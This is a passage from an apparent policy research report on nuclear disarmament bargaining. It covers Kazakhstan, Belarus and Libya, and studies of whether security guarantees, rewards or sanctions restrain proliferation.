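Kazakhstan had about 1,410 strategic warheads on its soil, the fourth-largest arsenal in the world, and 104 SS-18s, the heaviest Soviet missiles. As in Ukraine, Moscow controlled the launch codes. Kazakhstan also had Semipalatinsk, one of the two main Soviet test sites, where the Nuclear Threat Initiative counts at least 460 nuclear tests. Progressive Hub's *A conversation with Togzhan Kassenova about how Kazakhstan became a world leader* describes high rates of cancer, miscarriage and suicide among people living nearby. The poet Olzhas Suleimenov led a mass movement against the tests, which became part of the campaign for independence. Nursultan Nazarbayev, the republic's president, closed the site on 29 August 1991, while Kazakhstan was still part of the Soviet Union.

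Having just closed its nuclear test site, Kazakhstan could hardly have reopened it to test warheads of its own, but the closure did not settle the future of the missiles. In December 1991 Nazarbayev said that Kazakhstan would keep some weapons as long as Russia did. He also asked the United States to recognise his country and support its application to join the United Nations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kazakhs Won't Give Up A-Arms Till Russia Does*.

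Nazarbayev stayed vague for five months, probably on purpose, about whether Kazakhstan would keep its nuclear weapons. Early in 1992 Muammar Gaddafi of Libya wrote to offer many millions in aid if Kazakhstan kept the arsenal as "the first Islamic nuclear bomb". Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, now Kazakhstan's president, recalled the letter in Tengrinews' *Kadhafi called Nazarbayev to retain nuclear arsenal*. At the beginning of May Nazarbayev told Japanese television that Kazakhstan would keep nuclear weapons for at least fifteen years. The next day he told Japan's foreign minister that he had no alternative to keeping them unless Russia, the United States and China guaranteed his country's security. On 19 May, in Washington, he promised George H. W. Bush in writing to eliminate all the weapons within seven years.

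Public anger over the Semipalatinsk test site narrowed Nazarbayev's options but did not decide the terms of disarmament. He did not mention the site in the four-page letter he sent Bill Clinton in March 1993 to set out his concerns. Ukraine's public had also turned against nuclear weapons after Chornobyl, yet its parliament later demanded something in return for giving them up. Togzhan Kassenova, who wrote a history of Kazakhstan's disarmament, puts more weight on what the new state needed. *Atomic Steppe*, from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, summarises her argument that trying to become a nuclear power would have deprived Kazakhstan of foreign investment, access to markets and assurances of its sovereignty.

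### What Nazarbayev asked for and what he got

According to a March 1993 letter filed with the White House's *Letter to President Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan* (1993), Nazarbayev feared Islamic fundamentalism, wars in Central Asia and a Russia that might turn away from democracy and disarmament. He wanted at least $500 million to support a national currency if the rouble zone deteriorated further. Above all, he wanted "firm guarantees" from the nuclear powers against nuclear threats and other aggression, to coincide with Kazakhstan's accession to the NPT.

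The United States pressed Kazakhstan mainly by withholding a closer relationship. Anthony Lake, Clinton's national security adviser, had written in February that the administration could not expand ties until Kazakhstan settled the NPT question. In his June reply to Nazarbayev, Clinton praised a new joint venture with the oil company Chevron and promised a conference on business opportunities in Central Asia, but he did not mention the guarantees or the money for a currency.

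Kazakhstan's parliament voted to join the NPT that December, during a visit by Vice President Al Gore, and Nazarbayev took the accession papers to Washington on 14 February 1994. According to the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials* (1994), US economic aid to Kazakhstan would rise from about $91 million in 1993 to $226 million in 1994. The United States also committed $170 million in Nunn-Lugar money for dismantling weapons, in two instalments of $85 million. The aid totalled $396 million and was conditional on Kazakhstan's willingness to dismantle its warheads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Pledges $400 Million to Kazakhs* (1994).

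Ukraine, with about a third more strategic warheads, secured a comparable American package of $700 million the following month. It also had three times as many people, so Kazakhstan got more per person despite bargaining much less aggressively. Both parts of Kazakhstan's package arrived slowly. The first $85 million had gone unspent because the American and Kazakh governments did not agree on how to use it until December 1993. By October 1995 the Pentagon had notified Congress of $131.5 million for Kazakhstan but obligated only $45.3 million, according to the Department of Defense's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Assistance to Kazakstan* (1995).

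Private investment was potentially worth far more. American officials valued Chevron's Tengiz oil field project, the largest American investment in the former Soviet Union, at $20 billion. According to the White House's *Meeting with President Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan* (1994), Nazarbayev told Clinton that he had urged American executives to set up in Kazakhstan because their businesses would be "the main guarantee of our security".

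He already had reason to worry about Russia. He complained that it was restricting Kazakhstan's oil exports through its pipelines to apply political pressure. Russian television was saying that the northern border should change, although Russia had signed an agreement to respect it. Russia was also unwilling to pay Kazakhstan for the uranium in the warheads, and he warned that the whole dismantling process depended on payment.

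None of this committed another country to defend Kazakhstan, and Nazarbayev turned to Russia for protection. In November 1994 his government pushed an agreement on the remaining strategic forces through a hostile parliament, arguing partly that Russian forces would provide for Kazakhstan's military security. On 20 January 1995, weeks after Budapest, the two countries signed 17 documents in Moscow. *Political Aspects of Kazakhstan's Nuclear Policies* (Laumulin, 1995) lists among them steps towards joint armed forces and support for a single air defence system under Russian command. American officials expressed concern, but the United States had itself declined to protect Kazakhstan. The only alternative nearby was China, which gave Kazakhstan a separate assurance at about the same time. The last warheads left for Russia by the end of April 1995.

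### Project Sapphire

Kazakhstan could not launch the warheads, but it fully controlled a stock of bomb material. The Ulba Metallurgical Plant, in the east of the country, held almost 600 kg of uranium enriched to about 90 per cent, enough for about twenty bombs. The uranium was left over from making fuel for Soviet submarines. The plant was nearly bankrupt and had not paid its staff for months. *Project Sapphire* (Kassenova, 2022) describes how the government offered the uranium to the United States. In September 1993 the plant's director, Vitalii Mette, told an American diplomat, Andy Weber, about the uranium but not how much there was. In December a messenger brought Weber a note giving the quantity and enrichment.

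American officials then let a month pass, because they were busy with Ukraine and North Korea and nobody had done anything like this before. Nazarbayev agreed in February 1994 to let a technical expert visit the plant. Some officials in Washington would have preferred Russia to take the uranium, but the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, told Gore that the Americans could have it. Laumulin reports that the Russian atomic energy ministry thought the plant held only a small fraction of the uranium that was actually there.

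The removal took place that autumn, and the National Security Archive (2014) has published records of it. Thirty-one Americans spent four weeks at the plant, working twelve hours a day, six days a week, and packed the uranium into 448 containers. A night convoy carried it over black ice to the local airport, and US Air Force transports flew it to Delaware on 20 and 21 November. Trucks then took it to a plant in Tennessee to be diluted.

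The two governments kept the price secret, and estimates differ. Frontline's *Project Sapphire* gives $10 million to $20 million in cash and in kind, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative gives $25 million. Laumulin, a former Kazakh diplomat, put it below $20 million but thought an exact figure meant little, because much of the payment came as equipment and humanitarian aid, including medical supplies, computers and patrol vehicles. In 1995 he complained that compensation of about $20 million had still not arrived.

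Even $25 million is little more than $1 million for each bomb the uranium could have made. Kazakhstan probably accepted so little because it had already decided to disarm and was about to open its plants to IAEA inspectors. Countries seeking a bomb were showing interest in its nuclear facilities, so keeping the uranium would have brought risk and suspicion. The sale shows that a patron can cheaply remove bomb material when the owner wants to give it up, but it is little evidence of what it would cost to change an unwilling owner's mind.

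Kazakhstan has since benefited from its reputation. In 2017 the IAEA opened an international reserve of low-enriched reactor fuel at the Ulba plant, with $50 million from the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The United States also spent $150 million on a secret project with Russia and Kazakhstan to secure plutonium in the tunnels at Semipalatinsk, according to the Pulitzer Center. Kazakhstan has offered to store Iran's enriched uranium at Ulba as part of a peace deal between Iran and the United States, according to RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire*.

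### Belarus gives up its missiles and later hosts Russia's

Belarus had 81 SS-25 missiles, carried on heavy vehicles to make them hard for an enemy to find. Its leader, Stanislav Shushkevich, was a nuclear physicist who knew what they could do. Parliament ratified START I and voted to join the NPT in the same week of February 1993, when Ukraine had not yet done either. The foreign ministry later took pride in having set no "preconditions or reservations". Belarus was the last of the three to finish disarming, in November 1996, though Hoffman calls it the first.

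Belarus received American help with dismantling and the same memorandum as Kazakhstan and Ukraine. In early 1994 Kazakhstan ranked third among the former Soviet republics for American aid, behind Russia and Ukraine. Belarus, which had asked for the least, therefore received less than the other three republics that had nuclear weapons.

The arrangement lasted for about twenty-five years. After the disputed presidential election of August 2020, Western governments imposed sanctions on Belarus, and President Alexander Lukashenko came to depend more on Russia. In February 2022 some 30,000 Russian troops were in Belarus for exercises, and on the 24th they invaded Ukraine from there. Three days later a referendum removed Belarus's commitment to be nuclear-free and neutral from its constitution. Russia then supplied Iskander missiles that can carry nuclear warheads and adapted Belarusian aircraft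 to carry nuclear bombs.

In June 2023 Vladimir Putin announced that the first Russian nuclear warheads had arrived in Belarus, and in December 2024 Lukashenko claimed to have dozens. As of 2025, analysts working from open sources had no conclusive evidence that the warheads were there. Russia says it controls any warheads in Belarus, so Belarus still counts itself a non-nuclear member of the NPT, much as the European countries that host American bombs do.

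Belarusian officials blame the West for this. When he signed the storage agreement in May 2023, Defence Minister Viktor Khrenin cited the "non-fulfillment of the security guarantees" in the Budapest Memorandum, and the military doctrine of April 2024 repeats the argument. Western sanctions could plausibly breach only the clause on economic coercion, and even then the memorandum's remedy is consultation. The argument also doesn't explain why Belarus turned to Russia, which had broken its promises to respect Ukraine's borders and not to attack it. The memorandum gave Lukashenko a useful excuse, but his dependence on Russia better explains the decision.

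Belarus never built or bought a bomb, and the material inducements that outside powers offered it in the 1990s achieved their purpose. But nobody offered it a lasting reason to keep foreign nuclear weapons out, and its government later agreed to host them.

### Kazakhstan beside Russia

Kazakhstan shares a 7,644 km border with Russia and has about three million ethnic Russian citizens, many of them in the north. In August 2014, months after seizing Crimea, Putin said that Nazarbayev had created a state where none had existed before. In January 2022 Tokayev, Nazarbayev's successor, had to ask a Russian-led alliance for troops to help put down unrest.

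Five months later, on 17 June, Tokayev shared a stage with Putin in St Petersburg and refused to recognise the "quasi-state entities" that Russia had set up in Donetsk and Luhansk, in eastern Ukraine. Within a day Konstantin Zatulin, a senior member of the Russian parliament, replied that Russia raised no territorial questions with its friends, but that without friendship "everything is possible, as in the case of Ukraine". In clause 1 of Kazakhstan's memorandum, Russia committed to respect the country's borders without making this conditional on good relations.

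Kazakhstan has never officially said that Russia broke the memorandum. About 80 per cent of its oil exports leave through a pipeline across Russia, and Russia has disrupted the flow several times since 2022. A route across the Caspian Sea is growing but carries only a fraction as much. Tokayev's government therefore spreads its risks. In June 2025 it awarded nuclear reactor projects to both Russia's Rosatom and China's CNNC, and Kazakhstan is the closest security partner of the United States in Central Asia. Hoffman concludes that the memorandum has given Kazakhstan no usable security, and cites a warning from the Center for European Policy Analysis, an American think tank, that this balancing still depends on Russian restraint.

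### What a likely attacker's promise adds

In 1995 Laumulin thought the memorandum's ban on using any kind of weapon against Kazakhstan "extremely important", because critics had complained that earlier assurances covered only nuclear attack. He had reason to value the memorandum, since it included a Russian pledge on Kazakhstan's borders at a time when Russian television was questioning them. But the pledge could restrain a Russian government only if that government expected to be punished for breaking it. Any penalty would have had to come from the other signatories, and the memorandum did not oblige them to impose one.

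Such a promise gives the victim a document to point to and makes it harder for the attacker to claim that the border was never settled. Ukraine has used it this way. Kazakhstan has so far judged it safer to keep quiet, since accusing Russia might provoke the danger the promise was supposed to reduce. Hoffman wants the United States to stop offering such assurances and instead give disarming states a defence commitment like NATO's, though no American president was likely to offer one to Kazakhstan, a landlocked country between Russia and China.

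Nazarbayev's idea that foreign business would protect his country is more promising, because such business gives several powers something to lose. Chevron's stake gave Clinton's officials a reason to press Russia over the pipeline. The stake has not stopped Russia from interrupting the flow of oil, and no one can know whether it has helped prevent anything worse.

Kassenova still thinks that Kazakhstan chose correctly. In Shymkent.info's *Togzhan Kassenova and her book Atomic Steppe* (2023), she answered a question about the invasion of Ukraine by saying that Kazakhstan, as a pariah state, could not have attracted the foreign investment it needed to develop its natural resources and survive. Her argument is persuasive about the 1990s, for much the same reasons that made it hard for Ukraine to keep its warheads.

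## What brought Libya to hand over its programme in 2003?

Muammar Gaddafi took power in Libya in a coup in 1969, began seeking a nuclear bomb the next year and kept trying for three decades. In 1992 he also offered Kazakhstan money to keep its warheads. Libya was not an American ally like South Korea and Taiwan, and it had not tried to become one of America's friends, as the post-Soviet states had. The United States had bombed Libya in 1986, and Gaddafi wanted nuclear weapons to deter the same governments that eventually offered him rewards.

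### What Libya had bought

Gaddafi first tried to buy a finished nuclear weapon, but China, Pakistan and India all refused in the 1970s, according to *They Will Laugh at Us*, a study of the bargaining with Libya. At that stage he wanted to gain prestige in the Arab world and match Israel's arsenal. After American air raids hit one of his homes in April 1986, he spoke of the bomb as a way to stop the United States from attacking.

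Libya had ratified the NPT in 1975, and inspectors monitored its Soviet-built research reactor, so it had to hide its weapons work. Its main supplier was A. Q. Khan, a scientist who had helped build Pakistan's nuclear arsenal and sold nuclear technology through a smuggling network. Khan first offered Libya centrifuges in January 1984, but a Libyan official thought they were too advanced for the country's industry. Libya returned to Khan in 1989 and again in 1995.

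The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) describes Libya's nuclear procurement. In 1997 Libya received 20 complete centrifuges of an early design and parts for 200 more. In 2000 it received two centrifuges of a more advanced type and later ordered 10,000. It also bought about two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges spin as a gas. In late 2001 or early 2002 Khan's network supplied documents on designing and making a nuclear weapon.

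Very little of this worked. One centrifuge had passed a test by October 2000, and technicians began linking others into cascades, chains of machines that enrich uranium in stages. None of the cascades was complete when Libya moved the equipment in April 2002 for security reasons. The large shipments that began that December lacked the rotating parts that a centrifuge needs to work. Libya told the IAEA that it had never enriched any uranium. The agency found no sign that Libya had worked on a weapon, and concluded that it could not design or make the components of one.

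Libya and the United States both overrated the programme they were bargaining over. According to the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and the programme's director, Matuq Matuq, told the scholar Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer in interviews in 2005 and 2006 that it had been five years from a weapon. She considers this clearly unrealistic, and in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016) she describes a programme that failed repeatedly. American intelligence had also overestimated it, forecasting that Libya might be able to build a warhead by 2007. These overestimates may explain why the Americans took so much trouble over the programme and why the Libyans later felt they had received too little in return.

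### Lockerbie came first

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie and killed 270 people, 189 of them Americans. The United States and Britain indicted two Libyan intelligence agents in 1991. When Libya did not hand them over, the UN Security Council banned flights and arms sales to the country in 1992, and the next year it froze Libyan funds abroad and restricted sales of oil equipment. The United States already had broader sanctions of its own.

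Jentleson and Whytock report in *Who "Won" Libya?* that early in 1992 Gaddafi's envoys sounded out two former American officials and seemed flexible on both Lockerbie and weapons. Washington showed little interest. Libyan officials later told Braut-Hegghammer that they took this to mean they would get no reward for giving up the programme. In July 1995, with the UN sanctions in full force, Libya decided to step up the programme.

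By 1998 African and Arab governments were calling for an end to the UN sanctions, and American officials wanted a settlement before support for them collapsed. That August the United States and Britain proposed a trial in the Netherlands under Scottish law. The UN would suspend its sanctions once the suspects arrived, but the American sanctions would stay until Libya dealt with its weapons. Gaddafi could now get the UN sanctions suspended without first settling the weapons dispute. He still feared a trap, but agreed after the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, assured him in writing that the trial would not serve to undermine his government. The suspects reached the Netherlands on 5 April 1999.

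Secret talks between the United States, Britain and Libya began the next month. Martin Indyk, who led the American side, later wrote that at the first session Libya officially offered to end its weapons programmes. The Clinton administration did not pursue the offer, because its intelligence reports showed no imminent threat and the families of the Lockerbie victims insisted that the bombing be settled first. It suspended the talks in 2000 for fear of a leak during the presidential election.

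George W. Bush's administration resumed talks with Libya in London in October 2001, a month after the attacks of 11 September. According to Washington Monthly, Libya's intelligence chief, Musa Kusa, brought files on Islamist militants and spent the mornings discussing Lockerbie payments and disarmament with William Burns, an assistant secretary of state. Burns told the Libyans that the United States had no interest in overthrowing Gaddafi. He found them nervous about hidden American motives and reluctant to discuss nuclear weapons. At about the same time, Libya was paying Khan $100 million to $200 million for a complete enrichment plant. *They Will Laugh at Us* interprets this as insurance, because Gaddafi was exploring a deal but did not yet trust the Americans enough to stop building.

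### From the approach to London to 19 December

In March 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq, Kusa contacted British intelligence. According to the Washington Times (2004), Gaddafi offered to give up Libya's nuclear and chemical weapons materials and its longer-range missiles if Britain and the United States helped to end the sanctions and normalised relations. The approach was partly a reply to a letter that Tony Blair, the British prime minister, had sent Gaddafi the previous autumn, after Bush reportedly agreed that a weapons deal would bring normal relations.

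For the next six months the talks made little progress. Stephen Kappes of the CIA and Mark Allen of British intelligence ran them in secret. Bush kept out hard-liners in his administration who wanted Gaddafi gone, and he did not tell Israel. The Libyans asked for non-aggression pacts and other guarantees, and were told that they had to give up the weapons first. When Kappes and Allen met Gaddafi in Tripoli in early September, he angrily denied having any weapons.

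The CIA had an informant in Khan's network. In early October American and British officials intercepted the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship bound for Libya, at the Italian port of Taranto. They removed five containers of centrifuge equipment, which the manifest listed as "used machine parts", and let the ship sail on. John Bolton, the State Department's senior arms control official, planned to announce the seizure at a press conference, but the CIA's director, George Tenet, stopped him. On 7 October Allen and Kappes confronted Kusa with the evidence in private. Kappes reportedly compared Kusa to a drowning man and himself to a lifeguard.

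Within two weeks Libya let in American and British experts. The Libyans were fairly open about their missiles and their chemical weapons, which the Arms Control Association describes as Libya's most advanced programme, but they insisted that the nuclear work was for power generation. On 20 November, in England, Kappes gave Kusa a recording of Khan and Matuq discussing the enrichment plant. He also delivered a message from Bush expressing a "personal desire for friendship". When the experts returned in the first half of December, the Libyans admitted that they had wanted a weapon and handed over the warhead designs.

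American soldiers then captured Saddam Hussein in Iraq. Gaddafi tried to postpone the announcement and again asked for assurances that he would not be overthrown. He told Blair by telephone that he did not want to look as if he had given in and that he feared an American attack if he admitted to the programme. Blair promised a positive response from both governments. On 19 December Libya's foreign minister announced that the country would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Gaddafi endorsed the statement in one written sentence.

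### Removal and verification

In *How Gadhafi Lost His Groove*, Miller dates the joint American and British dismantling of the programme to the first four months of 2004. IAEA inspectors watched the enrichment equipment leave for the United States. Cirincione and Prasad (2004) report in *One Year Later in Libya* that everything Khan's network had supplied was out of the country by September, and that Libya had opened ten previously undisclosed nuclear sites by the end of the year.

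In a 2004 resolution sent to the United Nations, the IAEA's board noted "with concern" that Libya had breached its safeguards agreement over a long period. But by then Libya was cooperating. It applied the Additional Protocol from December 2003, although the protocol became legally binding only in August 2006, and gave inspectors more access than it required. In September 2008 the agency's director general reported that the issues were no longer outstanding. Libya had kept few papers on two decades of secret work, so on several points the agency said only that Libya's account was "not inconsistent" with the findings, meaning that no credible evidence contradicted it.

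### What Libya got, and when

Britain and the United States delivered the rewards in steps, mostly after Libya had met its commitments. The table combines the dates in Jentleson and Whytock with the later ones in *They Will Laugh at Us*.

| Date | What Libya had done | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| April 1999 | Handed over the two Lockerbie suspects | Suspension of UN sanctions |
| After August 2003 | Agreed to pay the victims' families $2.7 billion | End of UN sanctions |
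| February 2004 | Begun to dismantle the programme | End of the US travel ban; a US diplomatic office in Tripoli |
| April 2004 | Continued dismantling | First easing of US economic sanctions |
| September 2004 | Given up all the equipment from Khan | End of most remaining US sanctions |
| May 2006 | Kept to the agreement | Full diplomatic relations with the United States |
| June 2006 | Kept to the agreement | Removal from the US terrorism list; a joint letter with Britain on security |

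The end of the American sanctions was the most important of these for Libya's economy. American companies had built much of the oil industry, and four of them had left $2 billion in assets behind. The head of the state oil company said in 1999 that his engineers were searching junkyards for parts to recondition. By 2003 Libya was producing half as much oil as at its peak in the 1970s. The changes of 2004 allowed the American companies to return, and Libyan officials expected their bids to raise the price of new concessions.

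Many Libyan officials were nevertheless disappointed. Those Braut-Hegghammer interviewed in 2005 and 2006 felt "cheated and humiliated". The wider economic revival they had hoped for did not follow, and they complained of second-class treatment in international bodies. Within two and a half years of the announcement, however, the United States had delivered the main things Gaddafi asked for in March 2003, which contradicts the claim in Högklint's *The Four (not so noble) Truths about Nuclear Governance* (2025) that Libya went eight years without getting anything in return. An economic revival also required private investment and a stronger Libyan state, which neither Bush nor Blair could deliver.

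### What was promised about Gaddafi's safety

Libya wanted a security guarantee and did not get one. American negotiators repeatedly said they sought a change of policy, not of government, but the United States gave no formal written security assurance. Braut-Hegghammer reports that American and British negotiators signalled that they were willing to sell Libya arms. It remains unclear exactly what they promised.

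Britain signed a Joint Letter on Peace and Security with Libya on 26 June 2006. Each country undertook not to threaten or use force against the other's territory or political independence, which the UN Charter already required. According to Nguyen's *UK Offers Libya Security Assurances*, Britain also promised to help strengthen Libya's defences and to seek Security Council action if another state attacked it with chemical or biological weapons. The text that Britain sent to the United Nations (2006) also recalled its 1995 pledge to seek Council action on behalf of non-nuclear members of the NPT. If Libya were attacked, Britain was committed only to asking the Council to act, as in the Budapest Memorandum.

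The letter cannot have persuaded Gaddafi to disarm, since Libya had shipped out its equipment nearly two years earlier. According to Nguyen, Britain hoped the letter would encourage other countries to follow Libya's example. The United States, the country Gaddafi feared most, did not sign it. No one promised him help against a revolt either. Saif al-Islam told Braut-Hegghammer that one of his father's hardest considerations had been the risk that Western powers would later support a popular uprising, and in 2011 Britain and the United States supported one.

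### Fear, sanctions or normal relations?

Bush and his vice president, Dick Cheney, credited the invasion of Iraq. In the 2004 election campaign Bush said that Libya had understood that America would enforce its doctrine, and Cheney called the deal "one of the great by-products" of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Cheney often pointed out that Gaddafi had come forward five days after Saddam's capture. Richard Armitage, Bush's deputy secretary of state, said that the capture "didn't have anything to do" with Gaddafi's decision.

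Cheney's account, which credits Saddam's capture, doesn't fit the dates. The Libyans had admitted their nuclear ambitions and handed over the warhead designs before American soldiers found Saddam, and the capture nearly made Gaddafi withdraw. The invasion itself is a more plausible cause. Kusa approached London as American forces prepared to attack Iraq, and Gaddafi openly wondered whether Libya would be next. But Libya had offered to discuss its weapons in 1992 and to give them up in 1999, when no invasion was in prospect. Fear of an attack also gave Gaddafi a reason not to confess, because he thought the Americans would use an admission as their pretext. "They will laugh at us and document that we have WMD," he told his foreign minister. Six months after the fall of Baghdad, centrifuge parts were still on their way to Libya.

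Earlier threats had also failed. The 1986 air raids gave Gaddafi a stronger reason to want a bomb, and he retaliated with terrorism. Reardon (2010) concludes from this record in *Nuclear Bargaining* that threats and sanctions led Libya to escalate and that positive inducements worked.

Sanctions explain the decision better than fear does, but the economic harm they caused does not match its timing either. Libya's economic output fell by 30 per cent in 1993, and inflation reached 50 per cent in 1994. Gaddafi responded by expanding the nuclear programme the following year. By 2003 UN sanctions had been suspended for four years, and Libya's oil revenue had doubled since 1998 to nearly $12 billion a year. The American sanctions still kept out technology and investment that the oilfields needed, so by then the gains from ending them were a stronger incentive than the harm from their continuing.

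Jentleson and Whytock attribute Libya's decision to a combination of causes, and they divide American policy into three phases. Reagan relied on force and wanted Gaddafi removed, but failed. From 1989 to 1998 the United States built up UN sanctions and stopped seeking his overthrow, with mixed results. American policy succeeded after 1999, when it combined credible pressure with limited demands and with rewards that followed concessions. By 1998, Libyan officials who wanted foreign investment had also won an argument with the hard-liners, and al-Qaeda had become an enemy of both countries. They accept that American force played some part, but think it was probably not the most important factor.

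This explanation fits the long sequence of events well, but it explains less well why the decision came in late 2003. Most of these conditions had existed since 1999, and Libya made its largest purchases from Khan in the meantime. The United States caused part of the delay, because neither Clinton nor Bush made the weapons a priority until Lockerbie was nearly settled. The seizure of the *BBC China* explains much of the rest of the timing. Libya let in the experts within two weeks of learning of the seizure, and revealed its nuclear plans within three weeks of hearing the recording. Tobey, who worked on Bush's National Security Council, concludes in *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* that intelligence persuaded the Libyans that they were unlikely to succeed against such well-informed opponents.

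*They Will Laugh at Us* argues that keeping the seizure secret mattered as much as the discovery itself. If the Americans had wanted a pretext for war, they could have publicised the seizure, so their silence suggested that they would keep their word. Saif al-Islam later said, "We realized that we were dealing with friends and sincere people." This is plausible, but Libya was caught and reassured at the same meeting, so the timing does not show how much each contributed.

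The offer of normal relations is the most likely reason Gaddafi was willing to trade the programme. He had sought them from the start, and he made his largest concessions when Britain and the United States made the offer credible. The seizure of centrifuge parts bound for Libya then made further denial pointless. The Iraq war may have hurried him, but how much is uncertain because both governments had reasons to shade their accounts. Bush was seeking re-election when he credited the war, and Libyan officials may have denied being afraid out of pride. Nobody knows what became of the Libyan government's records after 2011.

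## Did guarantees and rewards do the work, or did threats?

In each of the six cases, the patron made offers and threats at roughly the same time, so one country's history rarely shows which mattered. Political scientists have tried to separate the two by comparing many countries. They usually record whether each country was working on a bomb, had a nuclear-armed ally or faced sanctions in each year, then estimate how much the alliances and sanctions affected its behaviour. The evidence is limited because only about thirty states have ever shown interest in nuclear weapons, most of them worked in secret, and scholars disagree about when several of the programmes began.

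Bell et al. (2023) credit the United States with many successes, including persuading Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to disarm, sanctions that deterred some states from starting programmes, cooperation with the Soviet Union, and deals under which Israel, South Africa and Pakistan kept their arsenals unacknowledged. Even if the whole list is right, it doesn't show whether protection, payment or fear mattered most.

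### Do protected allies want the bomb less?

In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, Bleek and Lorber (2014) combined statistics for many countries with a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They concluded that guarantees make the states that receive them significantly less likely to seek nuclear weapons. The South Korean case supports this only if the effect depends on the ally trusting the guarantee, because Park started his nuclear weapons programme when South Korea already had a defence treaty with the United States.

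Dan Reiter's *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) tested three forms of protection separately. It found strong evidence that stationing a patron's nuclear weapons in a country reduces that country's motive to build its own, only very limited evidence that an alliance does, and no evidence that stationing troops does. In Reiter's theory, protection reduces a state's fear of being abandoned, but a threatened state may refuse some forms of it, especially foreign nuclear weapons, for fear of being dragged into its patron's war.

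This is nearly the reverse of Lanoszka's view that allies care more about troops than about nuclear weapons on their soil. He cites Reiter as showing that troops curb proliferation, but the statistical tests did not find this. The disagreement may arise because tests covering many countries over many years mostly compare states that host troops with states that don't, while Lanoszka's claim is about what happens when a patron suddenly withdraws troops. South Korea's restraint after 1991 fits Lanoszka's view better.

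Lanoszka also presents evidence against assuming that an alliance is enough to keep a state from seeking nuclear weapons. More than half of the thirty or so states that at least considered nuclear weapons were aligned with the United States. Five of the fourteen NATO allies the United States had by the 1970s considered them, compared with one of the seven members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. Britain and France built arsenals. Of the earlier statistical studies he reviews, one found that having a major ally lowers the chance that a state will consider nuclear weapons. Another found that a nuclear-armed protector discourages states from going further but makes little difference to whether they have a programme at all. A third, which tested many possible causes, found only a weak link.

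Part of the confusion probably comes from grouping together states in very different positions. Monteiro and Debs (2014) argue in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* that only very powerful states and weak states without an ironclad guarantee decide that they need the bomb. Monteiro adds that a state must have the opportunity to build one as well as the wish, and that it will have the wish only if it faces a grave threat that no ally reliably protects it against. If this is right, a guarantee to a country that nobody threatens has no effect, and a data set that includes many such countries will make guarantees look less effective than they are for South Korea or Taiwan.

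A guarantee can also be too convincing. Sukin, in *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire*, argues that an ally may fear that its patron will escalate too readily, since most of the damage would fall on the ally. In April and May 2021, she had 1,233 people in the United Kingdom read about a Russian attack on a NATO member, and varied how credible the American commitment seemed. A more credible commitment increased support for spending on Britain's own nuclear forces, and Sukin found little sign that people saw American protection as a substitute for them. But Britain already has nuclear weapons, and wanting to improve an arsenal is a much smaller step than deciding to build one.

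### Asking the allies' own experts

Between November 2023 and March 2024, 110 foreign policy experts and officials from sixteen European members of NATO answered an anonymous survey. About a fifth were serving officials, and nearly a third were former officials. They rated their support for national nuclear weapons from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support), first in general and then in several imagined situations.

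Average support for nuclear weapons began at 1.9. It rose to 2.35 when the US president announced, without conditions, either that the United States would not defend the country or that American troops were leaving. It rose to 2.18 when the president threatened not to defend the country unless it spent more on its armed forces, and to 2.06 when the country doubled its defence spending without American pressure. Even after unconditional abandonment, the average respondent still opposed nuclear weapons, though less firmly. Nearly half said that the alliance with the United States was the most important reason their government was not seeking them.

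These results support the idea that allies react more to losing protection than to hard bargaining over it. However, only a flat refusal to defend had a clearly different effect from the conditional threat. The survey sample was too small to reliably distinguish the effect of a troop withdrawal from that of the threat. The sample was also not representative, and some respondents may have exaggerated their interest in a bomb to discourage Washington from leaving.

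South Korean opinion seems more volatile. In a 2024 survey of South Korean experts and officials, 53 per cent opposed their country getting its own nuclear weapons, but a majority would have supported it if an American government disparaged its allies and pulled back.

### Sanctions that nobody had to impose

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that sanctions on nuclear programmes have been more effective than their poor record suggests. He examined countries around the world from 1950 to 2000 and listed the occasions on which the United States imposed sanctions over nuclear weapons. He found that since the late 1970s sanctions have failed to halt programmes already under way but have deterred other states from starting.

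Suppose, for illustration, that twenty governments would like a bomb and that fifteen of them depend heavily on American trade and arms. Congress passes a law that makes the threat of sanctions believable, and fourteen of the fifteen give up the idea. The United States then imposes sanctions on the six that go ahead, nearly all of which have little to lose, and one stops. Anyone who counts only the sanctions imposed will see one success in six and conclude that sanctions don't work, although the threat of them prevented fourteen programmes.

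Nicholas Miller of Brown University reports that nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since. In his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, he attributes most of this decline to the deterrent effect of sanctions. He adds that recent programmes have all been in states outside the American sphere of influence, as one would expect if the threat of sanctions had deterred the others.

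In the same years, the NPT came into force (1970), and the main exporters of nuclear technology began to coordinate their controls after India's test of 1974. In a roundtable on Miller's later book, *Stopping the Bomb*, Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) largely accepted that sanctions had worked. But Julia Macdonald, one of the reviewers, thought it hard to separate their effect from that of the new export controls. Andrew Coe objected that Miller had left out the Soviet Union, which Coe thought had an unspoken agreement with the United States to keep both sides' friends from getting the bomb.

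Lanoszka raises the more direct objection that the United States pressured South Korea and Taiwan quietly, to avoid alarming China and Japan, so few other governments may have learned from these cases that American threats were serious. This is a fair point about the diplomacy, but it weakens the argument about legislation less, because Congress passed its sanctions laws in public and any government considering a nuclear programme could read them.

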